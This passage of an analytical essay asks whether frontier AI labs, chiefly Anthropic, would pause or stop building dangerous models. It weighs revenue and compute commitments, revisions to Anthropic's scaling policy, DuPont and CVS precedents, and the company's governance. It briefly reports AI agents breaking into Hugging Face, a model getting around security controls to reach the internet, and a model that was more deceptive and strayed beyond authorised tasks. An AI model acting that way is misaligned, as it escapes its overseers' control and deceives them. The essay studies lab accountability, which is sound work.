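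Anthropic's commitments for computing and infrastructure are more informative. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts them at $895.4 billion, well above the roughly $800 billion that Mowshowitz estimated from the first version of the filing. Of this, $70 billion is due within 12 months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments.

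At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in $68 billion in a year, slightly less than the coming year's bill for computing and infrastructure, which doesn't include staff pay. The full $895.4 billion equals about 13 years of revenue at that pace.

Anthropic has to pay for much of this capacity whether or not it uses it, but its customers have committed to spend far less. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage. Many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had contracts for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver. The company told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

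None of this forces Anthropic to rush out its next model. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the share sale, which raised a record $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic could cover the coming year's commitments from savings alone. A stop lasting several years would be much harder, because more than $800 billion of commitments would remain, and current revenue could not cover them unless the payments were spread over a very long period. Anthropic might be able to sell the spare capacity to other labs, but that would help its rivals continue the work it had stopped.

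Anthropic already spends about four times as much on computing for future models as on running current ones. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on running its models for customers.

Anthropic says in its prospectus that its success depends "in large part" on continuing to develop the most advanced models (Dotson, 2026, *Anthropic files S-1 paperwork for blockbuster AI IPO*). It also concedes that capabilities may advance faster than its ability to put matching safety measures in place. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, treats this as evidence of a basic conflict between the company's commercial and safety aims. Warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence by themselves, but these are more convincing because the company's spending is consistent with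 them.

The most important part of the filing concerns the automation of AI research. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as Anthropic's core business plan, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Yet Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that fully automating this research might increase the risk of people losing control of AI. Anthropic does worse on this condition than Philip Morris International, which can grow by selling something less harmful than cigarettes, because Anthropic expects to grow by doing more of what it considers dangerous.

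### How the other labs are funded

OpenAI earns less than Anthropic and loses more. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent roughly two dollars for each dollar it earned. Its customers may care less about having the very best model, since many people use ChatGPT for everyday tasks that older models do well. Hobart points out that Anthropic's early customers were largely software engineers at companies that adopt AI quickly. Such customers are likely to notice when a rival pulls ahead. But OpenAI needs investors to cover its losses, and they are paying for what its future models might earn.

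Google DeepMind is in a much easier position. Advertising brought in about three-quarters of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2024. If Google stopped training more capable models tomorrow, nearly all of its advertisements would still run, although it might eventually lose search users to a rival's chatbot. Alphabet also earns money from other labs' progress. It owns a stake in Anthropic and is one of four suppliers to which Anthropic has pledged a combined total of at least $389.9 billion.

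Google's models nonetheless did worse than Anthropic's and OpenAI's on the tests of misuse safeguards and cheating. Another source of income makes it easier for a company to be careful, but doesn't guarantee that it will be.

Safe Superintelligence tried to avoid the problem by having no products. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion from investors, who valued it at $32 billion. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that November, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever still saw advantages in not competing daily for customers. But he said the company might change its plan if superintelligence took a long time to build, or because there was value in people seeing powerful AI at work. Having no revenue is a misleading way to pass the test, because practically the company's whole value still depends on the hazard. Its investors can get their money back only if it builds superintelligence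 or sells something on the way there.

### What a month's delay costs

Suppose that a new generation of models would raise Anthropic's revenue by 20 percent. Its third-quarter revenue works out at about $5.65 billion a month, so each month's wait would cost

$5.65 billion × 0.20 ≈ $1.1 billion.

This assumes that customers would adopt the new model immediately, the company's other revenue would stay flat, and no customers would leave while waiting. It also counts revenue rather than profit, but the difference is small here because running the models for customers cost only about 15 percent of revenue in the first half of the year.

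The 20 percent is a guess. Revenue more than doubled in each of the first two quarters of 2026, so a very successful model might be worth much more. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Cost of one month's delay |
|---|---|
| The new model raises revenue by 10 percent | $0.6 billion |
| It raises revenue by 20 percent | $1.1 billion |
| It raises revenue by 50 percent | $2.8 billion |
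| It raises revenue by 20 percent, and customers who provide 5 percent of existing revenue leave for a year | $4.5 billion |

In the last row, losing customers costs the lab three times as much as the wait itself. A rule that made every lab wait would prevent most of that loss, so labs have a good commercial reason to want one.

Anthropic could afford these sums. On the 20 percent assumption, even a year's delay would cost about $14 billion, roughly a tenth of the cash it had before the share sale. Shareholders may not object much. The share price rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay of at least six weeks, although the rise could have had other causes. The founders also hold 50.1 percent of the votes, which gives them some protection from shareholders who disagree.

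The pressure is more likely to affect close decisions. A manager may have to decide whether an ambiguous test result justifies another month of work. If the model is fine, the month will have cost the company about a billion dollars. If it isn't, most of the harm may fall on other people. That can influence how the result looks even to an honest manager.

### Income that Anthropic has refused

The Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to allow every lawful military use of its models, because this would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk".

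*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September, a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

The contract Anthropic gave up was worth only about four days of its revenue in early 2026. The larger risk was that other customers would stay away, and Anthropic warns investors that they still might. But the refusal concerned how people use an existing model, and it did not slow development of the next one.

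The limit on autonomous weapons, unlike the one on surveillance, has some bearing on catastrophe, since Amodei argued at the time that AI was not reliable enough to run such weapons without people. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said had similar limits, so the military did not have to go without frontier AI.

Anthropic gave up more, relative to its size, when it stopped selling to companies under Chinese control in September 2025. Amodei later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars, at a time when the company was earning about $5 billion a year. The refusal directly reduces the danger that an authoritarian government will get hold of powerful AI. It does little to prevent a lab from losing control of its own models, and it may increase that danger by giving Chinese companies another reason to build their own models.

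Zero data retention makes misuse harder to notice, so Anthropic's reversal on it is a better test of whether income affects decisions about catastrophic risk. Zarkesh, a former employee, attributes the reversal to competitive pressure. That is one person's account, but Mowshowitz lists trouble over data retention among the reasons for the weak third quarter, so the pressure was probably real. Anthropic has turned away particular customers and uses on principle, but it seems to have found it harder to keep a precaution that would have applied to its ordinary business customers.

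### Whether success pays for safety

The main defence of a lab's commercial business is that it pays for safety research and gives the lab influence. Both claims have some merit. Researchers need access to the most capable models to study how they fail, and those models cost billions of dollars to build. A company with Anthropic's income can also survive defying the Pentagon, which might have ruined a smaller company.

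Outsiders can judge how a lab uses its influence by the bills it supports and the political donations it makes. On that evidence, Anthropic's record is better than its main rivals', though its draft federal bill was a poor use of the influence it had gained.

The claim about research is harder to check. Suppose a tenth of the $9.7 billion Anthropic spent on research computing in the first half of 2026 went to safety. That would be $970 million, far more than nonprofits could spend. It would also leave about $8.7 billion for making models more capable.

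Whether the world gains from this depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. Suppose a rival spends 5 percent of its research money on safety and Anthropic spends 10 percent. If $1 billion of research money moves from the rival to Anthropic, safety research gains $50 million and capabilities research loses the same amount. But if the $1 billion is new to the industry, safety research gains $100 million and capabilities research gains $900 million. The defence then works only if a dollar of safety research can make up for nine dollars spent on capabilities.

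Much of the money is probably new. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times what it had been a year earlier, and OpenAI's was growing quickly too, so Anthropic cannot have grown only by taking customers from its main rival.

The percentages in these examples are invented because outsiders have no reliable figures. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence, but outsiders couldn't check whether it kept that promise. The team broke up in May 2024, and that month Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised computing power.

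An ordinary financial audit would not solve this problem. Auditors can confirm what a lab spent on computing, but they have no accepted rule for deciding how much of it was for safety. Teaching a model to follow instructions faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a lab could double its reported safety budget by relabelling work it was already doing.

A lab that says its profits pay for safety could report the share of its research computing that goes to safety, much as Philip Morris International reports the share of its revenue that comes from smoke-free products. Philip Morris publishes that figure every quarter, and shareholders can sue if it is false. For the lab's figure, someone would have to agree with the lab on what counts as safety research, inspect its records of which teams used the computing power, and publish the result. Embedded evaluators could do this if the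 lab gave them access to those records and let them publish.

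## Would the lab stop?

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in most refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making any CFCs that reputable evidence showed were endangering health by depleting the ozone layer.

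DuPont took 13 years to agree to stop making CFCs. The US banned them in most spray cans in 1978, but DuPont argued that the science was too uncertain to justify further limits. In 1980 it helped found an industry group to fight them, and it soon cut back its own search for substitutes. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The next year DuPont began to support international limits, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to roughly halve the use of CFCs in rich countries by the end of the century.

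In February 1988, three US senators asked DuPont to honour its promise. Its chief executive, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March, saying that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts. On 15 March, a scientific panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere too. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

By then DuPont could stop at little cost. CFCs brought in about 2 percent of its sales, the treaty was going to shrink the market for every producer, and DuPont was well placed to sell the replacements. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that regulation suited the company because the replacements would sell at higher prices. The old promise probably still did some good, since it gave the senators something to hold DuPont to.

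The pharmacy chain CVS acted much faster. In February 2014 it announced that it would stop selling tobacco by 1 October, and it finished a month early. It expected to lose about $2 billion a year in sales, less than 2 percent of its revenue, and selling cigarettes conflicted with its aim of becoming a health-care company. Jennifer Polinski and colleagues (2017), several of whom worked for CVS, studied household purchase records. They found that smokers who had bought cigarettes only at CVS were 38 percent more likely to stop buying them after the change. CVS's main rivals, Walgreens and Rite Aid, continued to sell tobacco.

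A firm can do some good by leaving a market even if its competitors stay, because some customers won't bother to go to another shop. An AI lab could expect a smaller effect, because a business that has built its software around one lab's model would probably switch to another lab's rather than give up AI.

Comparing the two cases suggests four things that make a promise to stop credible:

- **An observable trigger.** Outsiders can tell whether the event that obliges the firm to stop has happened. CVS named a date. DuPont named "reputable evidence", and as late as March 1988 it could still say there wasn't enough.
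- **A named decider.** Everyone knows who must make the decision, and preferably it is someone who loses nothing by stopping. DuPont judged the evidence against its own product.
- **A survivable cost.** The firm can stop without destroying itself, as both companies could.
- **Difficulty in revoking it.** The firm would pay heavily for going back on its word. CVS changed its corporate name to CVS Health, so returning to cigarettes would have been humiliating.

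### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a stronger promise than DuPont's. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach one of the policy's danger levels before the matching safeguards were ready. An edition from that period, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, had a section headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling". The contents page of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has no such heading.

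The new version replaces the pause with risk reports, a few conditions tied to competitors, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals such as finding new ways to prevent model theft. Anthropic grades its own progress on the roadmap and says the goals are not hard commitments.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. First, it had found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a line. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such a trial ended there were more powerful models. Second, Washington had lost interest in regulating AI for safety. Third, some of the safeguards the policy would eventually require might be impossible for one company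 to implement alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, had concluded that nobody could yet protect a model against top-priority attacks by the most capable governments.

Williams and Freund add that the old promise gave Anthropic a reason to delay declaring a model dangerous, because it would then have to pause. They thought Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use its escape clause, or drop the promise openly, and they preferred the last. Their first reaction had been rather negative, but they changed their minds, partly because they had never thought the company likely to pause.

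Critics call this a broken commitment, although Anthropic rewrote the policy before the policy required it to pause. But it was getting close to that point. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that its latest model had not reached the policy's next threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. It replaced the policy two weeks later. Williams and Freund also fault the company for letting people believe that the promise was firmer than its escape clause allowed.

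DuPont's history suggests that the case for honesty, though good, undervalues promises a firm may not want to keep. DuPont did not want to keep its promise, but the senators could still quote it. Under the old RSP, anyone who thought Anthropic had crossed a line could have demanded that it pause or explain itself, whereas now they can demand a report.

### What the policy requires now

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it clarified that it is free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not commit it to pausing. The July text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still requires the company to delay its work under certain conditions, all of which depend on competitors.

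| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
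| A competitor has a better precaution that would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor is close behind and its precautions are weak | Nothing specific |

The last row is not in the policy, but it follows from the others and matters most. A single reckless rival releases Anthropic from the duty to delay, even if everyone else is careful. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which does not commit it to pause.

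A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to help double the rate of progress. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI's help. Anthropic says it is trying to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which has proved hard to define. That may well be true, but it has changed the definition twice since February, while its models were approaching the threshold.

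On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what current models had done. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Ortutay reports that METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and that METR thought help from AI was much of the reason.

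People wanted a promise to pause for a situation much like this one. But the July policy would force Anthropic to delay only if it had clear evidence that no rival was near, or strong evidence that all the relevant rivals were safe. OpenAI is so close that Anthropic could hardly claim the first, and nobody has published evidence for the second.

### What OpenAI and Google promise

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains an unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI does. Under the charter, a typical trigger might be that project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The clause was still in the charter in 2025, when OpenAI had been competing with Anthropic for four years.

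OpenAI's promise addresses the usual objection to stopping, because the firm would hand its lead to a careful rival instead of leaving it to whoever came next. Anthropic's RSP contains no such promise. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close enough to winning. Companies seldom conclude that their main competitor deserves to win, and OpenAI has never had to explain why Anthropic does not qualify.

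OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is more specific. In the trial version of December 2023, OpenAI said it would not develop a model further if the risk remained "Critical" after safeguards. In the April 2025 version, it said it would halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and in November it released another Astra model. The release is consistent with the rule if OpenAI had specified such safeguards by then, but it shows how short a halt could be when OpenAI both writes the safeguards and decides whether they are adequate.

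Google DeepMind has never made a firm promise to stop training. Its September 2025 framework calls for a review of the safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, before Google releases a model that has reached certain dangerous levels. It also calls for a review before large-scale internal use of some models that could speed up AI research. These rules restrict what Google does with a finished model, but would not by themselves keep it from training the next one.

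| Promise | Trigger | Who judges it | What must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP, 2023 to early 2026 | A capability level reached before its safeguards are ready | Anthropic | Training and release |
| Anthropic's RSP, July 2026 | A threshold for automating research, plus conditions about rivals | Anthropic | Development and release, for as long as the conditions hold |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A careful rival close to success | OpenAI | Competition with that rival |
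| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | "Critical" capability without specified safeguards | OpenAI | Further development |
| Google's framework, 2025 | A dangerous capability level | Google | Release, and some internal use, until a review |

Every lab judges for itself whether to stop. Anthropic's old policy and OpenAI's framework have the clearest triggers, but each company can also change its own document. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a revision until the day it takes effect.

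### What the labs have held back

A lab's actions are better evidence than its words, provided one checks which work stopped. A lab that delays a release may keep using the model itself, and one that delays training can still research better methods. A halt stops all work on more capable models, at least temporarily. The most complete step is to leave the field permanently.

Anthropic had a Mythos model running inside the company by February 2026. In April it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before others learned to attack it, and it released a model of the same class to the public only in June. This staged release was a real precaution against hacking, but it did little to slow the development of more powerful AI, because Anthropic's own staff had the model all along.

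Later that June, the public lost access to the new models for several weeks because the government, not Anthropic, suspended them under export controls (Fortune, 2026).

The first known training pauses came in the summer. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but said the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions to slow down. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

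That month OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety there, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. It is impressive that OpenAI gave up a finished product because of how it behaved. But its customers did not wait long for a better model, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

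Anthropic's November announcement covered several decisions that some news reports treated as one. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model. Separately, the company delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January.

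| Decision in 2026 | What the lab held back | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | General release of Mythos-class models | Delayed release |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, summer | Some training, for two weeks and several weeks | Delayed training |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most powerful models | Delayed training |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra, replaced by a later model | Cancelled release |
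| Anthropic, autumn | General release of new frontier models | Delayed release |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model, for at least six weeks | Delayed training |
| Anthropic, from November | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones, for 14 days | Delayed use inside the company |

None of these is a halt, let alone a permanent exit. The labs have shown that they will accept delays of weeks, and sometimes give up a product, when they dislike what they see, but we can't tell from this what they would do if a problem took two years to fix.

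### How much the November delay slows things down

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. It may be a substantial commercial sacrifice, but it would probably have much less effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime, and what they discover can go into the training run when it begins.

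Lifland expects the 14-day wait to slow progress more than the delay to pretraining, because the wait applies again with every model that advances the frontier, while pretraining starts late only once. If Anthropic kept up the wait throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, he estimates, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which Lifland thinks would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these figures are uncertain because they come from a model of events that have not happened.

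In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a reader called Archimedes raised a different doubt: Anthropic may have just finished pretraining a set of models and planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the pause barely slowed its work. Another commenter replied that an employee would expose such a trick. The embedded evaluators could also determine whether this happened, if they can see the training schedule and report what they find.

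Other changes are harder to dismiss. *Anthropic hits pause on its next AI model to improve safety* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Those people could have helped it win the race. Unlike the summer pauses, the November delay followed no known incident, so it is better evidence that the company will act before something goes wrong.

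The pause lacks a public test for when training can resume. Amodei says that the company required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had met, and that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. If training resumes on time, outsiders will have to trust that the company met the standard and did not lower it.

### "We would stop"

Amodei makes his broadest promise in a parenthesis, where he says he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

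The trigger is a change of mind, which outsiders can't observe. It is also very demanding. Anthropic's leaders could conclude that they don't know how to make their next model safe, that they won't find out in time, and that the risk is terrible, yet still believe that somebody could build AI safely in principle. Read literally, the sentence would not require them to stop. DuPont's promise was better in this respect because it depended on evidence of harm, not on whether a harmless CFC was conceivable.

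The sentence leaves the decision to "we", which presumably means the company's leaders. The company's founders hold just over half the votes, but the sentence names no person or body with a duty to act. It also would not be hard to revoke, because Amodei could omit it from his next essay without needing a board vote.

Anthropic's position is least bad on cost. It could afford to stop training for a year, though probably not for several. But DuPont gave up 2 percent of its sales, while Anthropic would be giving up what investors bought its shares for. Amodei may be sincere, but the people most likely to notice that he ought to stop would still have to persuade someone whose company, fortune and life's work all give him reasons to continue.

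The lab's promise to stop fails on what would trigger a stop, who would decide, and how hard the promise is to revoke. It passes on cost only if the stop is short. Outsiders shouldn't count on it as more than a statement of good intentions.

### The case against stopping alone

The labs' main defence is that stopping alone would make things worse. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

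RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, puts the argument in numbers. If things have about an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic leads the rush to powerful AI, and only a 60 percent chance when somebody else does, then Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

That conclusion assumes that nobody follows. Suppose the others also stop with probability *q*, and that the chance of a good outcome is then 95 percent. Stopping is the better choice if

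0.95*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*) > 0.80,

which means that *q* must be more than about 57 percent. Few people would put the odds of every rival following Anthropic that high. But the answer depends heavily on how much worse the rivals are. If they would do nearly as well as Anthropic, with a 78 percent chance of success, *q* needs to be only about 12 percent. Judging by the tests of finished models, the smaller gap is nearer the truth if OpenAI would take the lead, and the larger one if xAI would.

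A pause also need not be permanent. Lifland thinks that the US should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would restart only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and would then go as slowly as possible without losing. A lab that stopped for three months and found that no other lab had joined it could likewise start again. It might lose the lead, but it would still have influence.

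Competition with China is the strongest reason against a long pause, but it doesn't explain why the American labs can't agree to a short one among themselves. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at up to 6 to 12 months, so if the American labs all paused together for three months, they would probably still be ahead.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. Over the summer, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI development if necessary, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed their letter within hours. DuPont's history supports the view that a company can leave a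 business far more easily once a treaty binds everyone, but DuPont also spent years resisting the rules that eventually made leaving easy.

### A promise that depends on rivals

Even if the labs are right that none of them should stop alone, their promises can still be specific. A lab could promise today to stop if its rivals do, and say exactly what that means.

Under such a promise, Anthropic might agree to train no model beyond a stated level of capability for 90 days once OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had all published the same commitment. An outside evaluator would decide whether a model had reached that level and whether each company was keeping its commitment. If any company broke it, the others could resume training. The promise would not restrict Anthropic until all four rivals had made it too, so the fear of falling behind is no reason to withhold it.

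Someone would have to choose the measure, and a lab might make progress that the measure doesn't capture. Inspectors would need access to every company. A Chinese lab could catch up during the pause, although the promise could include an exception for that. These difficulties are reasons to argue about the terms, and publishing a draft would start the argument.

Anthropic's existing conditions about rivals are a start, but they use phrases such as "clear evidence" and "strong evidence", and Anthropic decides when the conditions apply. Anthropic defends this by saying it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. That is a good reason to let outsiders with access to several labs decide instead.

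Anthropic could also make a promise harder to withdraw by putting it in its separate SB 53 framework, which the law obliges it to follow. The maximum fine is $1 million, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue, so a public finding that the company had broken the law would matter more. A contract with the other labs, or a rule that Anthropic must give a year's notice before changing the promise, would bind the company more tightly.

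Anthropic has an upcoming deadline that would suit such a promise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap calls for a policy framework on the speed of AI development by that date, around the time the pretraining delay is due to end. If the framework specifies which rivals must agree, what they would all stop doing and who would check, those rivals will find it much harder to claim that nobody asked them to stop.

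## Who has the power to order a stop?

If Anthropic stopped training new models for several years, its shareholders, including staff who hold shares, would lose money, and its suppliers would lose orders. Its leaders might sincerely want to stop and still fail, unless someone had the authority to order a stop over the objections of those who would lose out.

Some of the likely objectors have more than one reason to object. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers financing to help pay for it. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock on 20 November. Google, which is both a supplier and a competitor, bought about $10 billion of it and has agreed to provide up to $10 billion more under certain conditions. During a long halt, Anthropic would probably have to ask companies like these for more time to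 pay.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic divides power among several classes of stock, according to its prospectus. The table combines information from the prospectus and Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders | General matters, with at most 49.9 percent of the vote | Yes |
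| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1 percent of the vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees who are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors. The founders' single Class F share gives them enough votes to choose the other three, however many shares public shareholders buy.

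The trust had four trustees when Anthropic filed its prospectus: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. The trustees could take technical advice, but if they got most of it from Anthropic's managers, they would be relying on the people they are meant to oversee.

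The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but the founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted in Stokel-Walker (2026), *As Anthropic Goes Public*, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

### Who can overrule the trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can check the trustees' power. The required majority grows over time because Anthropic expected to need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful.

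In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous author loops (2026) found that the corporate charter in force shortly before the share sale had no provision for other shareholders to override the trust. Those shareholders could convert the trust's special stock into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent. Loops concluded that the way to dismantle the trust must be in the trust's own agreement, which was not public in early October.

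Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Requiring the employees' support would be a real protection, because the founders couldn't act alone. But the employees are an odd choice for this check, since they work for the founders and many own stock that a halt would make less valuable.

The founders' control can also lapse. The Class F share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it, but the trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

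### If the trust wanted a halt and the founders did not

If the trustees read an alarming risk report and decided that Anthropic should stop training its next model, they could not order it to stop. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can give advice and choose directors.

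So the trustees would have to persuade the four directors they elect. If all four voted for a halt, they would outvote the other three, and the board could instruct the chief executive to stop. But in early October, one of those four seats had been vacant since May, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei could probably have decided a three-to-three vote on a halt.

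The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat. They could also remove and replace any of their own directors who refused to support a halt. That would take time, and the trust has a vacancy too. With four trustees, a two-to-two split might mean nothing happens.

If the board did order a halt, the founders could not dismiss the trust's directors with their 50.1 percent of the general vote alone. To do that, they would have to win over the employees and overrule the trust. The board could try to dismiss Amodei, as boards normally can with a chief executive, but he and the other founders could ask the staff to leave with them.

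The trust could probably get training stopped for a while if its trustees agreed, its board seats were filled and its directors were willing to fight for it. Keeping it stopped would depend on the employees. The outcome is also less certain than it should be because, as Frazier notes, the prospectus doesn't explicitly give the board the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic could fix that by stating who decides on a halt and how quickly.

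### Founder control and the mission

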